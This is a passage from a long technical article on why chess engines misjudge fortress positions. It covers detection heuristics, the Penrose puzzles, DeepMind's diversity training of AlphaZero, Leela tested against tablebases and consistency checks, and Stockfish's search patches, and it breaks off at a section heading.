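No threshold for the change in score can separate these draws from the wins, because the score changes less in the won rook ending than in the fortress. A threshold would also depend on the engine's scale. Guid found that Rybka's scores lay closer to zero than Crafty's for the same positions, so half a pawn meant different things in the two engines. If an engine scores positions by winning chances and already gives the attacker 99%, a real win can add only one percentage point.

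### Requiring a rise of half a pawn

In *Endgame fortress handling*, Tsvetkov proposed that an engine declare a draw if one side led by more than three pawns, less than a quarter of the pieces' total value (not counting pawns) was left on the board, and the score had risen by no more than half a pawn over the last ten moves by each side. He argued that requiring no rise at all would be too strict, because the score shifts a little even in a dead fortress as pieces move to better or worse squares. He excluded positions with more material because they may contain pawn breakthroughs that the engine can't see yet.

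This rule compares scores as the game goes on, but Tsvetkov also suggested a version for use inside the search, which compares the scores at ply 5 and ply 25. He guessed that the rule would lower the engine's rating by at most about half an Elo point, and might raise it if it steered the engine away from fortresses. He listed six positions and said the rule would identify each as a draw, but posted no engine scores for them. He later doubted one of them, a queen against two knights, because he had overlooked a way for the queen to break in.

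The limit on material prevents some false alarms. It excludes the starting position without Black's queen and the position Jazz misjudged, where about 40% of the pieces' value is still on the board. The rule does cover the locked position from Schilde, which has only a queen and a bishop besides the kings and pawns, and it would correctly declare a draw there based on Rybka's scores. But the rook ending also meets every condition. If Rybka 2.1c shuffled for ten moves without finding a checkmate, the rule would declare a draw in a won position. An engine that used the rule in its search might avoid entering the ending.

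Slow wins cause the same problem in other endings. In OneTrickPony's thread, the programmer Uri Blass objected to treating a long run of moves without captures or pawn moves as a lack of progress. Many endings take more than 30 such moves to win, and Blass thought these endings were more common than real fortresses.

The rule can also miss fortresses. A deeper search may bring the queen to squares that the evaluator scores too highly, so the score jumps although the attacker has made no progress. Mistakes by the defender can also raise the score. In *is this a fortress?*, another forum discussion, a user described an engine that gave up two of White's pawns in its analysis when it could have moved the king back and forth. This increased Black's lead, though H. G. Muller thought White could hold the draw easily. The rule also misses fortresses in which the attacker's lead is less than three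 pawns. To include those with a rook against a bishop or knight, Tsvetkov suggested lowering the required lead to 1.5 pawns and the permitted rise to 0.2 or 0.3.

Another possible check is to compare engines. Ferdy, a poster in Tsvetkov's thread, had given 45 engines one second each on eight drawish endings with at most six pieces. An engine got full marks for an evaluation within half a pawn of zero and none for one beyond four pawns. Fire 4 did best with 67% of the points, while Houdini 4 earned 59% and Rybka 2.3.2a only 10%. So a second engine may expose an error that the first repeats at every depth. But this test had no won positions either, so an engine that evaluated every position as zero would have come first.

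Muller objected to waiting 20 plies for a warning. Most of Tsvetkov's examples have features that an evaluator can recognise without any search, such as a trapped king, long chains of locked pawns, or bishops on opposite-coloured squares. Muller wanted programmers to put that knowledge into the evaluator, as the developers of the engine Crystal later did, and doubted that any search trick could replace it.

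## AlphaZero and the Penrose positions

Programmers can write the kind of knowledge Muller wanted into a hand-made evaluator, but a neural network has to learn it from its training positions. DeepMind tested whether AlphaZero could do this, using positions developed from the Penrose position that engines score as won for Black.

The Penrose Institute, founded to study consciousness through physics, published that puzzle in March 2017. White has a king and four pawns against a king, a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. But Black's king, queen and rooks are stuck among Black's own pawns at the edge of the board, and White's pawns hold those pawns in place. Only the bishops can move, and all three are on dark squares. White's king and pawns stand on light squares, so the bishops can never attack them.

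White has seven legal moves. Four take the king to another light square, and all four draw. The other three, capturing either rook or pushing the pawn that confines the black king, lose because they let Black's pieces out. A person who notices this hardly needs to calculate. White keeps moving the king between light squares, Black keeps moving the bishops, and the game is drawn by the fifty-move rule. White can't force a win either because, as Penrose explains in Futility Closet's *Black and White* (2020), Black can keep the bishops together so that the white king can't capture them.

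Engines misjudged the position by a wide margin. In ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017), Fritz 13 put Black 31.72 pawns ahead, and Houdini 5.01 still had Black ahead by 24.91 at depth 34. Doggers, in *Will This Position Help Understand Human Consciousness?*, reports that Stockfish 8 gave Black a lead of 28 after five minutes.

The institute blamed the three bishops, because they multiply the number of positions an engine has to search. A small experiment by ChessBase supports this. Fritz 13 found the draw in seconds when two of the bishops were removed, but not in a reasonable time when only one was removed. The stuck pieces leave 26 dark squares free, so one bishop has at most 26 possible placements, two have 325, and three have 2,600. A lone bishop soon has to repeat a position, while two or three can avoid repetition until the fifty-move limit.

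### What Penrose took it to show

Joyce, writing in the mathematics magazine *Plus*, describes Penrose's long-held view that human thought contains an element no algorithm can reproduce. A computer can only follow algorithms, so it would lack that element. Penrose has suggested that quantum effects in the brain might be responsible for it, though he calls the idea controversial. The institute invited people to send in solutions and hoped to scan the brains of the fastest solvers to see what happens at the moment of insight.

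The puzzle is weak evidence for this view, because the reasoning that reveals the draw is easy to program. In *Penrose Puzzle*, a discussion among engine programmers, one poster pointed out that a simple check for blocked pieces would show that only the bishops can ever move. That leaves three bishops against a king, for which a computer can build a tablebase in about a tenth of a second. Engines don't make such a check because their developers want them to beat other engines, and the check would rarely help with that.

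Frederic Friedel, who wrote the ChessBase article, thought the puzzle was a poor test because engines would hold the draw anyway. He preferred a composed position he had published in 1992, in which White is far behind in material and can draw only by sacrificing more. In that position, an engine playing White would choose the wrong plan and lose.

### Fifty-three test positions

Tom Zahavy, a DeepMind researcher, became interested in Penrose's puzzles because people could solve some of them and strong programs couldn't, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI System Beats Chess Puzzles With ‘Artificial Brainstorming’*. For *Diversifying AI*, he and his colleagues put together 53 positions. Seventeen are based on the 2017 puzzle, and 12 on another Penrose position with a similar idea. The team composed 18 more blocked positions and took six from earlier work on fortresses, including two from the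 game at Schilde. Many of the variants add or remove a piece, as Steingrimsson had done to test Leela.

The task was to give the right value for each position, on a scale where 0 is a loss, 0.5 a draw and 1 a win. A program solved a position if its value after search was within 0.25 of the truth. This tolerance is generous, because a value of 0.74 counts as correct for a draw although it is almost halfway to a win. On Stockfish's current scale, a score of +1 would also pass for a draw, since a 50% chance of a win and a 50% chance of a draw give an expected score of 0.75. Parts of the appendix use a stricter tolerance of 0.1, so results from different parts of the paper are comparable only if they use the same tolerance.

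The set has the same weakness as the earlier fortress tests, because 46 of its 53 positions are draws. A program that called every position a draw would score 86.8%, far more than AlphaZero, Stockfish or Crystal scored without training on the set. The set is good at exposing programs that mistake draws for wins, but it barely tests whether they mistake wins for draws.

The other seven positions include some traps. In one, White's knight keeps Black's pieces locked in, and White wins by walking the king over to capture a pawn. When the researchers tried a web version of Stockfish, which was not running at full strength, it scored this position as a draw.

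### Training on the problem positions

AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. After each game, training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)²,

where v is the value it gave a position and z is the result of the game. A fortress that came up in training would produce draws, and these would correct the evaluator. But the games normally begin from the starting position, and two strong players would hardly ever reach a position with three bishops on dark squares and a queen stuck behind its own pawns.

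The researchers therefore let AlphaZero start games from the 53 positions. They didn't tell it the answers, so it had to find them from the results of its own games. They used a smaller training set-up, called the "fast configuration", and ran one million simulations of Monte Carlo tree search per position.

| Training | Share of test positions solved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 3.64% |
| Self-play from the 53 positions | 96.23% |
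| The same, with more varied play and a varied no-progress counter | 100% |
| Self-play from a random part of the set, tested on the rest | 88.24% |
| Self-play from one Penrose position and its variants, tested on the other's | 11.76% |

The rise from 3.64% to 96.23% is strong evidence that AlphaZero had failed to learn the right values because the positions were missing from its games. The type of network and the search stayed the same, so AlphaZero was capable of representing those values. *Diversifying AI* points out that the result also answers Penrose, since an ordinary algorithm solved the positions by trial and error.

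Two positions remained unsolved until the researchers varied the no-progress counter at the start of the games. Making AlphaZero choose its moves more randomly had not been enough. Varying the counter may have helped because a game that starts with it close to 100 soon ends in a draw, which gives the network an example of the right value early in training.

The tests on held-out positions show that little of the training carried over. The 88.24% is 15 correct answers out of 17. Since the researchers split the set at random, many test positions would have had near copies in the training set, differing by a single bishop or pawn. Calling every position a draw would also solve about 15 of 17 randomly chosen positions, so this result can't show whether the network had learned to tell fortresses from positions that only look like them.

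The 11.76% corresponds to 2 out of 17, so the test was probably on the 2017 position, which has 17 variants, and not the other, which has 12. Fifteen of the 17 variants are draws, so the network hadn't even learned the crude rule that strange, blocked positions are usually drawn. The main text and the appendix describe the training positions for this test differently, so it's unclear how much the network had seen. By both descriptions, it had trained on fortresses and still failed on a new kind.

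Zahavy told Quanta Magazine that the choice of training games largely determines how a program will generalise, but in this test choosing the games produced little generalisation. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, told the magazine that in his experience reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) usually produces a program that solves the problem it was trained on but can't transfer the skill.

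One practical advantage of the repair is that nobody needs to know the right answer beforehand. A developer who suspects that a position is a fortress can add it to the training games and train the network on the results. The results are only useful if both sides play well enough, because if the defender keeps opening the barrier, the network will learn to evaluate the position as lost. The developer also still has to find the position.

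Some of the reported percentages don't match the stated sizes of the test sets. A solve rate of 3.64% corresponds to 2 positions out of 55, but the set is said to contain 53. Scores on the set of 15 harder puzzles, which require several correct moves in a row, are fractions of 17, such as 11.76% (2 of 17) before the special training and 76.47% (13 of 17) after it. The researchers may have removed two positions from each set between experiments. The difference doesn't affect the main result.

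AlphaZero scored 40.88%, rather than 3.64%, on the same kind of test after training in the "full configuration", again with one million simulations. This training took about a week instead of less than a day. Each training step used 4,096 positions instead of 1,024, and the program stored only a tenth of the positions from each game, so its training data came from a wider range of games. These differences may explain the gap, although a different tolerance or version of the set could also have contributed. Either way, the 3.64% comes from an unusually weak version of AlphaZero, and special training would have had less room to improve the stronger one.

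### What more search corrected

With the full configuration, increasing the search from one million to 100 million simulations raised AlphaZero's score only from 40.88% to 45.28%, which is two or three more positions solved. The researchers couldn't run more simulations because the search tree would no longer fit in memory.

Stockfish 15 improved more, from 42.3% after two minutes to 56.6% after 20, a gain of about seven or eight positions. Crystal, a version of Stockfish with code for recognising fortresses, rose from 54.48% to 58.49%. In two minutes, Crystal did nearly as well as Stockfish did in 20. Stockfish 15 dates from 2022, and its developers say version 18 evaluates fortresses significantly better.

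Search helps in some of these positions because the attacker can run out of ways to avoid a draw. *Diversifying AI* shows this for the second Penrose position. White has only two legal moves, both with the king, and both draw. The network's raw value, its static evaluation, wrongly gave White a win after either move, but search changed the value to a draw. Only one of Black's bishops can move freely, and the other pieces have very few squares, so the search probably reached many repeated positions.

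In the 2017 position, search changed the value just as much but didn't correct it. The raw value again had White winning, even though White has only a king and pawns, and the searched value had White losing. Both were wrong, though a user who saw such a large change might assume that the search had found something. The network also gave about the same probability to every legal move, including the three that lose. After training on the problem positions, it gave the right values both before and after search, with a draw for the king moves and a loss for the others.

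The researchers' notes on Stockfish suggest that the attacker's freedom of movement matters most. In the 2017 position, Stockfish recognised the draw with one bishop but not with two. The extra material could also explain this, and the researchers suggest that engines may misjudge positions beyond a certain material lead. But the second Penrose position was easier for Stockfish when they gave Black an extra rook. The rook fills the square the king had been stepping to and has no moves of its own, so only one bishop can still move.

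Extra pawns can also make the draw harder to find. In one variant of the 2017 position, Black has one bishop and three additional pawns. Stockfish correctly scored this variant as a draw, but failed to do so when Black had a fourth additional pawn. The researchers saw this as another sign of a material limit, but the extra pawn may also give Black more pawn moves, each of which restarts the fifty-move count.

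### A team of ten players

*Diversifying AI* mainly tested whether several different players could solve positions that a single AlphaZero couldn't. If each player trains on somewhat different games, a position unfamiliar to one may be more familiar to another.

The ten players share one network, with an extra input that tells it which player to be. Player 0 trains only to win. The other nine also receive a reward for playing differently, so that the total reward for a move is

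r = λ · r_game + (1 − λ) · r_diverse,

where λ sets how much the game result counts. To calculate the second part, the program keeps track of how often each player has each kind of piece on each square. It then compares a player with the most similar other player. If D is the distance between their averages and ℓ is the desired distance, the diversity reward is proportional to

1 − (D/ℓ)³.

When two players are too similar, this number is positive, and a player gains by reaching positions more typical of itself than of the other. The reward falls to zero at the desired distance and reverses beyond it, to keep the players from becoming so unusual that they play badly. The resulting players differed in when they castled, where they put their pawns and which openings they chose.

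With 100 million simulations per player, the team solved 30 of the 53 test positions (56.6%), including both of Penrose's originals. It had not trained on any of the 53. A single AlphaZero solved 24. The team's score appears to count a position as solved if any of the ten players gave the right value, and scoring this way requires knowing the answer.

Someone who doesn't know the answer needs a rule for choosing a player. The simplest rule is to choose the player with the highest value for its best move. Another is to do the same after subtracting the search's exploration term, which is larger for moves with few visits, so that a high value based on little search counts for less. A third, the gap rule, is to choose the player with the lowest value among those within a small margin of the highest, which is meant to avoid choosing a player just because it overestimates its move.

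None of these rules suits a fortress well. Suppose the attacker is to move in a drawn position, and three players give values of 0.50, 0.93 and 0.95. The first value is right, but choosing the highest value selects 0.95, and the gap rule with a margin of 0.05 selects 0.93. Subtracting the exploration term doesn't help much either, because the term measures how thoroughly the search has tried a move, and the error is in the evaluator. After 100 million simulations, the term is tiny for a move with most of the visits. If the defender is to move and the values are 0.50, 0.07 and 0.05, the same rules select the right player, but only because the right value is also the most optimistic.

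The measured gains from choosing a player were correspondingly small. With the fast configuration, the team with a selection rule solved 2.94% more of the Penrose set than player 0 alone. With the full configuration, it solved 0.61% less, which was within the statistical error of 0.89%. An appendix chart labelled as the full configuration has gains close to those the text gives for the fast one, so the researchers may have mixed up the two. Choosing with knowledge of the answer gave a further 9.86% with the fast configuration and 4.41% with the full one, although the wording leaves some doubt about whether these gains are over the selection rule or player 0.

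Disagreement could still be a useful warning. If one player gives a draw and nine give a win, a person can look at the position or run a slower check. How well this works depends on how often the players also disagree about ordinary wins, which the puzzle scores don't measure. It would also miss errors that all the players share. If the 56.6% counts any player's correct answer, all ten were wrong about the other 23 positions. Allison Liemhetcharat, a computer scientist who has worked on teams of robots, told Quanta Magazine that diversity was unlikely to solve the problem of generalisation completely.

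Training the team took no more games than training a single AlphaZero, because the ten players divided the games among them. Running the team takes about ten times as much computation, since every player has to search the position. The researchers tried to avoid this by choosing one player before the search, based on the raw values or the policy, but this did no better than player 0 alone. They also trained separate networks from different random starting points, which together solved more positions than any one of them, but each additional network requires another full training run.

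To check whether the benefit came only from searching ten times, the researchers compared the diverse team with repeated searches by player 0 on Lichess puzzles. The diverse team did better at every team size and amount of search they tried.

The team did better in ordinary games. The researchers played its members against AlphaZero from 74 opening positions, repeating each pairing 500 times with different random choices. Player 0 scored 54.25%, a lead of about 30 Elo points. Choosing a player separately for each opening raised this to 57.18%, or about 50 points, and an ideal choice would have given 60. To choose a player for each game, the researchers applied the gap rule to every player's results in the other games from the same opening, rather than using the players' values. An unfamiliar fortress has no earlier results, so someone would first have to play the position out many times.

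## Leela Chess Zero: from failing on fortresses to building one

AlphaZero learned the fortresses it trained on and few others, so it may have learned particular positions without learning what makes a barrier hold. Leela copies AlphaZero's design and is easier to study because its networks are public. In a 2021 paper, Steingrimsson, the grandmaster who asked engine programmers for a formal definition of a fortress, used fortresses as a causal test of Leela. A causal test involves changing a position slightly and checking whether the engine's answer changes when it should and otherwise stays the same.

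In the Penrose position from 2017, for example, the game would still be a draw if Black had another dark-squared bishop, but an evaluator that mostly counts pieces would give Black a higher score. Removing the white pawn that confines Black's king would change the material by only one pawn, but it would let Black's pieces out. An evaluator that scored every strange, blocked position as a draw would be correct with the extra bishop, but it would wrongly score the position as a draw after the pawn was removed.

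Testing Leela on altered positions requires knowing the right answer for each one, and with many pieces on the board that means relying on experts. Other researchers have avoided this by testing Leela on endgames that tablebases cover, or by checking whether its answers are consistent with each other.

### Leela's moves against exact results

*On the Road to Perfection* (Haque, 2021), a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, compared Leela's moves with tablebases for endings with three to five pieces. The test used positions where some legal moves lead to a better result than others. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, but not if it only delayed a win.

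The thesis covers nine three- and four-piece endings in full and a 1% sample of one five-piece ending (king, queen and rook against king and queen). Without search, Leela played the move its policy gave the highest probability.

| Pieces | Mistakes without search | With 400 simulations | With 800 | With 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.0092% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four | 0.2306% | 0.0034% | 0.0012% | 0.0004% |
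| Five (one ending) | 1.8573% | 0.0857% | 0.0516% | 0.0278% |

In the 20.6 million four-piece positions, searching with 1,600 simulations reduced Leela's mistakes from 47,581 to 89. Search works well here because it can often reach a promotion, the capture of a piece or a checkmate. The five-piece ending was harder, especially in drawn positions. Without search, Leela made mistakes in 5.2% of the drawn positions and 1.1% of the won ones.

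Haque also tested an early, much weaker Leela network. With 1,600 simulations, it made 79,991 mistakes in the four-piece endings, more than the strong network made without search. Overall, better training reduced mistakes more than this amount of search did, although the weak network with search did better than the strong one without it in queen against rook.

To see which positions were difficult, Haque sorted them by decision depth. For a won position, this is the number of plies to checkmate with best play. For a drawn position, it is the longest checkmate that can follow a losing move. Without search, the strong network made more mistakes at depths with few positions, even when the depth was small. The network may have seen fewer of these positions in training, but Haque counted positions in the tablebase, not in the training games.

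*Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024) reports that a small search removed all errors at decision depths below 35. That can't be true of every ending, because the thesis describes a mistake at depth 33 that remained after 1,600 simulations.

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero*, a later paper from the Alberta group (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023), compared the two engines' networks without search on a wider set of endings. Leela made fewer mistakes in the drawn positions of all seven four-piece endings. Stockfish did better in most five-piece endings, including four of the six sets of drawn positions. Leela's advantage in draws didn't extend to all the larger endings, let alone to fortresses with long pawn chains.

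These tests count only wrong moves, so they would miss a fortress that Leela scores wrongly while still playing moves that keep the draw.

### When more search led to the wrong move

Haque found a few positions in which search replaced a correct move with a wrong one. In one, White has a king, queen and rook against a king and queen, and is in check. Two moves win and three only draw. The policy ranked a winning move first, and so did the search for its first 36 simulations. From the 37th simulation to the 80,187th, the search ranked drawing moves first. Doubling the search from 400 to 800 simulations, and then to 1,600, would have produced the same wrong move each time.

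This can happen because the policy influences Monte Carlo tree search less as visits accumulate, so the search comes to depend mostly on the evaluator's values. If the evaluator misjudges many of the positions that follow a move, a longer search can override a correct policy.

In another position, White has a pawn one step from promotion against a rook. Two king moves win, while a third only draws. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, the network gave the drawing move a value of 0.91 and the winning moves 0.85 and 0.39. The policy also ranked the drawing move above the winning ones. Leela needed about 12,000 simulations to switch to a winning move.

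More search can correct a wrong evaluation suddenly. In a race between two pawns, Leela ranked a drawing king move above a winning pawn move for the first 1,600 simulations. In the winning line, both pawns promote, and then a check wins Black's new queen, 15 plies from the start. At about 2,200 simulations, the search reached positions there with values above 0.99, and the pawn move's average value jumped. Leela chose the pawn move from 2,700 simulations on.

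In a conference paper with the same title as the thesis, Haque, Wei and Müller conclude that deep search eventually overcame such errors in the endings they analysed. It could do so because each of these positions contains a win that the search can reach, whereas a fortress contains no win for the attacker.

### Comparing Leela's answers with each other

Tablebases can't check a position with 20 pieces, but the rules of chess still imply that some positions have the same value. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) used this to find mistakes without knowing the right answers. If an engine gives very different values to two positions that must be equal, it is wrong about at least one of them.

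They used four checks:

- **Forced move:** if a player has only one legal move, the value should be the same before and after it.
- **Recommended move:** the value should also stay about the same after the move the engine considers best.
- **Colour swap:** exchanging White's and Black's positions, along with the turn to move, should give the same value for the player to move.
- **Rotation and reflection:** if there are no pawns and neither side can castle, turning or mirroring the board should change nothing.

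Fluri and colleagues ran Leela with 400 simulations per position. For the first three checks, they used 400,000 positions from games between strong human players. For the fourth, they randomly generated 200,000 positions without pawns, because these are rare in such games. The values again run from −1 to 1, so a difference of 0.5 is half the distance from a draw to a win.

| Check | Values differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
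|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and reflection | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Colour swap | 0.4% | 0.01% | less than 0.01% |

Large differences are rare, but some are serious. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because White could now force checkmate.

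More search made Leela more consistent, but the improvement was slow. In the recommended-move check, Leela's evaluations differed by more than 0.25 in 11.2% of positions with a single evaluation, 0.2% with 400 simulations and 0.03% with 3,200. The eightfold increase from 400 to 3,200 simulations reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold.

Fluri and colleagues found failures more often by searching for them with a genetic algorithm than by testing random positions. The algorithm repeatedly altered and combined the positions whose evaluations changed most when the board was rotated. With 1,600 simulations, the evaluation changed by more than 0.5 for between 0.2% and 0.5% of the positions it tried, compared with 0.05% of random ones. The Leela experiments took a total of 73.5 days on a single graphics card.

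### Why a fortress can pass these checks

Suppose an engine gives the attacker in a fortress a value of 0.99 both before and after the recommended queen move. It passes that check. It also passes if the value stays at 0.99 after a forced move or when the colours are swapped. The rotation check can't be used on most fortresses because they contain pawns. These checks detect only differences between evaluations, so they miss an error that is about the same size in every position compared.

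Like the Bellman equation without reward or discount, the recommended-move check accepts any constant value along a line of shuffling moves.

The value has to fall eventually, because the game ends in a draw. If it falls evenly from 1 to 0 over 100 plies, it changes by only 0.01 per ply, well below the smallest threshold in the table. Fluri and colleagues deliberately ignored changes of about this size, because some drift is normal as a game nears its end. If the value stays near 1 and collapses just before the fifty-move limit, the check could detect the collapse only if the test includes a position from that late stage.

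Comparing the first position with one 100 plies later would expose the error in either case, but that requires playing the fortress out, which takes about 100 searches instead of two. The attacker may also prolong the game with pawn moves or spoil its position with a sacrifice, in which case a fall in the score would not prove that the first value was wrong.

Steingrimsson's kind of test relies on knowing that a particular extra piece can't affect the result, which the general checks don't require. Even then, the size of the change in score can be misleading. If an extra bishop raises the attacker's score from +5 to +8, the scores look inconsistent in pawns, but both correspond to a win probability of almost 100%. The causal test also needs a change that breaks the fortress, or one position whose true value is known.

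Fluri and colleagues found inconsistencies in Stockfish 15.1 too. They let it search about 81,000 positions per move to match Leela's playing strength with 400 simulations. Sadmine and colleagues had allowed each engine 400 positions in their test with search, which heavily favoured Leela.

Stockfish with its older, hand-written evaluator had to search about 4.1 million positions to reach the same strength, and it was then more consistent than the neural network in most of the checks. When it searched only 81,000 positions, this advantage disappeared. Fluri and colleagues took this as slight evidence that the amount of search affects consistency more than the quality of the evaluator does. They also warned that passing the checks doesn't show that an engine is right.

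### A fortress against Stockfish

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game from the 23rd Computer Chess Championship, a tournament between engines, in which Leela was right about a fortress and Stockfish was wrong. Leela, using a network with 190 million parameters, had a lost position but drew by building a fortress.

At one point only a king move to g7 held the draw. Stockfish scored the position at +7 after searching 11 billion positions, and its score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. Monroe and Chalmers put the chance of winning with a score of +3 at over 99%. Some of those moves must have been captures or pawn moves, since the fifty-move rule would otherwise have ended the game.

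Monroe and Chalmers later tested a larger network, with 243 million parameters, on the same position without search. Its policy gave the king move a probability of 92.8%. For Leela's side, its value output was a 2.2% chance of a win, 76.3% of a draw and 21.5% of a loss. When this network plays its policy's first choice, its rating is about 2,350, far below Stockfish's. Even so, its single evaluation of this position was better than the one Stockfish reached with 11 billion evaluations.

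The separate draw figure matters here. The three percentages correspond to an expected score of

0.022 + 0.763/2 = 0.404.

From this number alone, a user would see only a slightly worse position and not that the network expects a draw.

A high draw figure is better evidence of a fortress when one side is far ahead in material or another engine gives that side a winning score, because most balanced positions between strong engines are likely to be drawn anyway. A user could look for positions that Stockfish scores above +3 but Leela rates as likely draws. This would add little computing time, since one evaluation by Leela's network is quick next to a long Stockfish search. It is unknown how many won positions this would wrongly flag as fortresses. Agreement between the two engines would be weaker evidence, since Stockfish's network now learns from Leela's evaluations.

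The 21.5% chance of a loss is harder to interpret, because the network learns to predict the results of games, including those in which the defender makes a mistake. Only one move draws, so predicting some risk of a loss may be reasonable even if the position is a draw with best play.

### A rook behind a pawn

Another example in the same paper comes closer to a causal test. In a different game against Stockfish, Leela, playing Black, trapped White's rook on b3 by moving a pawn to b4, and went on to win. Stockfish's score turned against White only several moves later, even though it was searching hundreds of millions of positions. The larger network, again without search, preferred the pawn move and gave Black a 40.3% chance of a win, 54.1% of a draw and 5.6% of a loss.

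Monroe and Chalmers then removed White's pawn on b2, which had helped to trap the rook. This improved Black's material balance, but the network's estimate of Black's winning chances fell to 17.1% and its estimate of a draw rose to 77.7%, so Black's expected score dropped from 67% to 56%. The probability its policy gave to the pawn move fell from 37% to 4.8%. If the network had mainly counted material, Black's expected score would have risen.

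This is good evidence that the network responded to the trap. The paper reports no such change to the fortress, so the draw figure for the fortress could still depend on something other than the barrier.

### What may explain the difference

One possible explanation is the type of network. AlphaZero used a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from nearby squares, so it takes several layers to connect distant pieces. The newer Leela networks are transformers, the type of network behind language models. Their attention layers let each square draw on information from all 64 squares. Monroe and Chalmers found that some parts of these layers linked squares according to how a particular piece moves, while one part linked squares of the same colour. This information would help to judge whether a bishop or queen can get past a barrier, but they didn't show that the network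 used it to evaluate the fortress.

Their controlled experiment supports a narrower claim. They trained small networks on the same games with three ways of representing where squares lie relative to each other. The best method predicted moves correctly 59.3% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the simplest, but its accuracy at predicting results rose only from 89.1% to 89.5%. The test covered ordinary positions and compared transformers only with each other. *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess* (Czech, Blüml and colleagues, 2023), which Steingrimsson co-wrote, found that better input features improved AlphaZero's design more than switching to a transformer did.

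The separate draw output can't be the whole explanation either. Leela's networks have had it since 2019, including the strong network that Haque tested in 2021. It lets a network assign a high probability to a draw, but the network still has to learn which positions are drawn.

The larger network may have learned about fortresses from its training data, which consisted of 500 million games, with about 200 positions each, that an earlier Leela transformer had played against itself. One of the network's outputs was trained directly on the results of these games. AlphaZero's improvement on the 53 test positions shows how much training on the right games can help. But Monroe and Chalmers don't report how many fortresses their training games contained.

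The network may also look ahead to some extent within a single evaluation. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found that Leela's network represents future moves internally and that its output depends on them in some positions. Looking ahead could help it find the king move to g7, but is less likely to explain the draw figure, which concerns a defence lasting dozens of moves.

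A simpler possibility is that the players had already been shuffling their pieces for some time. The network's inputs include the no-progress counter and the previous seven positions, so they would then have suggested a draw. Running the network on the same arrangement of pieces with the counter at zero and no history would show how much its evaluation depended on those inputs.

We can't tell from a single game which explanation is right, because the newer networks differ from the older ones in design, size and training data. Monroe and Chalmers also chose the game because Leela had succeeded in it. If Leela recognised only one fortress in ten, it might still produce an impressive draw over many hundreds of tournament games, and its failures would attract less attention.

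A fairer test would be to train a convolutional network and a transformer of similar size on the same games, then test both on fortresses and on nearly identical positions in which the attacker can break through. Repeating the test with more fortresses in the training games would show how much the data matter. Monroe and Chalmers trained each of their small networks on one graphics card, so a first version needn't be very expensive, although networks that small may fail because they lack capacity.

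### Leela in 2025 and 2026

Leela has held at least one more fortress since then. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) describes a game from April 2025 in which Stockfish again evaluated the position as a near-certain win, though Stockfish did win the match. A second game makes it less likely that the first was a fluke, but it too was chosen after Leela had succeeded.

The published results for Leela's newest networks mainly concern playing strength. Monroe and colleagues report that the 2026 version of their design added over 100 Elo points. That gain is weak evidence of how well the network handles fortresses, because they barely affect a rating.

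Match results have the same limitation. RamaChess' *Stockfish 18 vs Leela* lists 968 games from the Computer Chess Championship, of which Stockfish won 262, Leela won 100 and 606 were drawn. Stockfish scored 58.4% of the points, a lead of about 59 Elo. The collection includes an engine evaluation of every move, so someone could search the draws for long stretches where the score stayed above +3. Some of those games would be missed wins, and a person or a slower analysis would have to separate them from the fortresses.

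## Stockfish: eight years of patches

Leela can spend a long time evaluating each position, but Stockfish depends on a very fast evaluator, so its developers have dealt with fortresses mainly through small changes to the search and to how the engine uses its scores. Each change, or patch, has a commit message in which the programmer gives the reason for it and the results of the test games. The website Next Chess Move (NCM) keeps copies of these messages.

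A patched version of Stockfish usually plays two matches against the current version, one with short games (ten seconds per player, plus a tenth of a second per move) and one with longer games. Some also play a third match with very long games.

### Random draw scores

The first patch addressed the reverse of a fortress, a lost position that Stockfish scored as a draw. *Dev Builds » 20181014-1833* (VandeVondele, 2018) gives an example from an engine tournament. If Black moves the queen to e6, White pushes a pawn to d5 and wins. Stockfish still scored the position as a draw at depth 50.

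Many lines in this position end in a repetition, and they all score exactly zero. Stockfish tended to settle on one repetition and return to it at every depth, without looking closely at the alternatives. VandeVondele's patch adds a tiny random amount to each draw score, and this amount can change each time the search reaches the same position. With the patch, Stockfish follows different drawing lines at different depths, and it found White's winning reply at depth 23.

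The patch failed the tests with short and long games and passed only with very long ones. VandeVondele argued that the problem matters more when the engine has more time. The patch does little for a fortress that the engine scores at +5, because it changes only the scores of draws, and the search has to reach some draws first.

### The shuffle extension

By May 2019 Stockfish had a "shuffle extension", a rule that made it search lines without captures or pawn moves beyond the normal depth. Such lines end in a draw by rule if they go on long enough, so the extra depth could let the search reach that draw. VandeVondele removed the other parts of the original patch after two matches of very long games showed that the extension was enough by itself (*Dev Builds » 20190502-1722*, 2019).

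The extension lasted only until November. MichaelB7 (2019), in *Dev Builds » 20191104-2301*, lists four drawn positions that Stockfish had once needed the extension to solve. In one of them, all 16 pawns are on the board and each white pawn is blocked by a black pawn directly in front of it. White has a rook against a bishop and can't get through. By then Stockfish could solve all four without the extension, on a single processor core and without tablebases.

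The first version of the extension had also made the search get stuck in a loop in a position that White can win, but only with a rook check. White has a rook, a bishop and a pawn one step from promotion against two queens. The message gives no reason for the loop, but an extension can cause one if it adds a ply for every ply searched, because the search then never gets closer to its horizon.

Without the extension, Stockfish found the rook check in 38 seconds. At depth 35 it still preferred to take a queen with the pawn, with a score of +0.03, so anyone who had stopped the search there would have seen a draw. Its score for the check then rose to +1.25 at depth 38 and +1.71 at depth 50, as Guid and Bratko expected in a won position.

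### Lower scores, and less trust in stored ones

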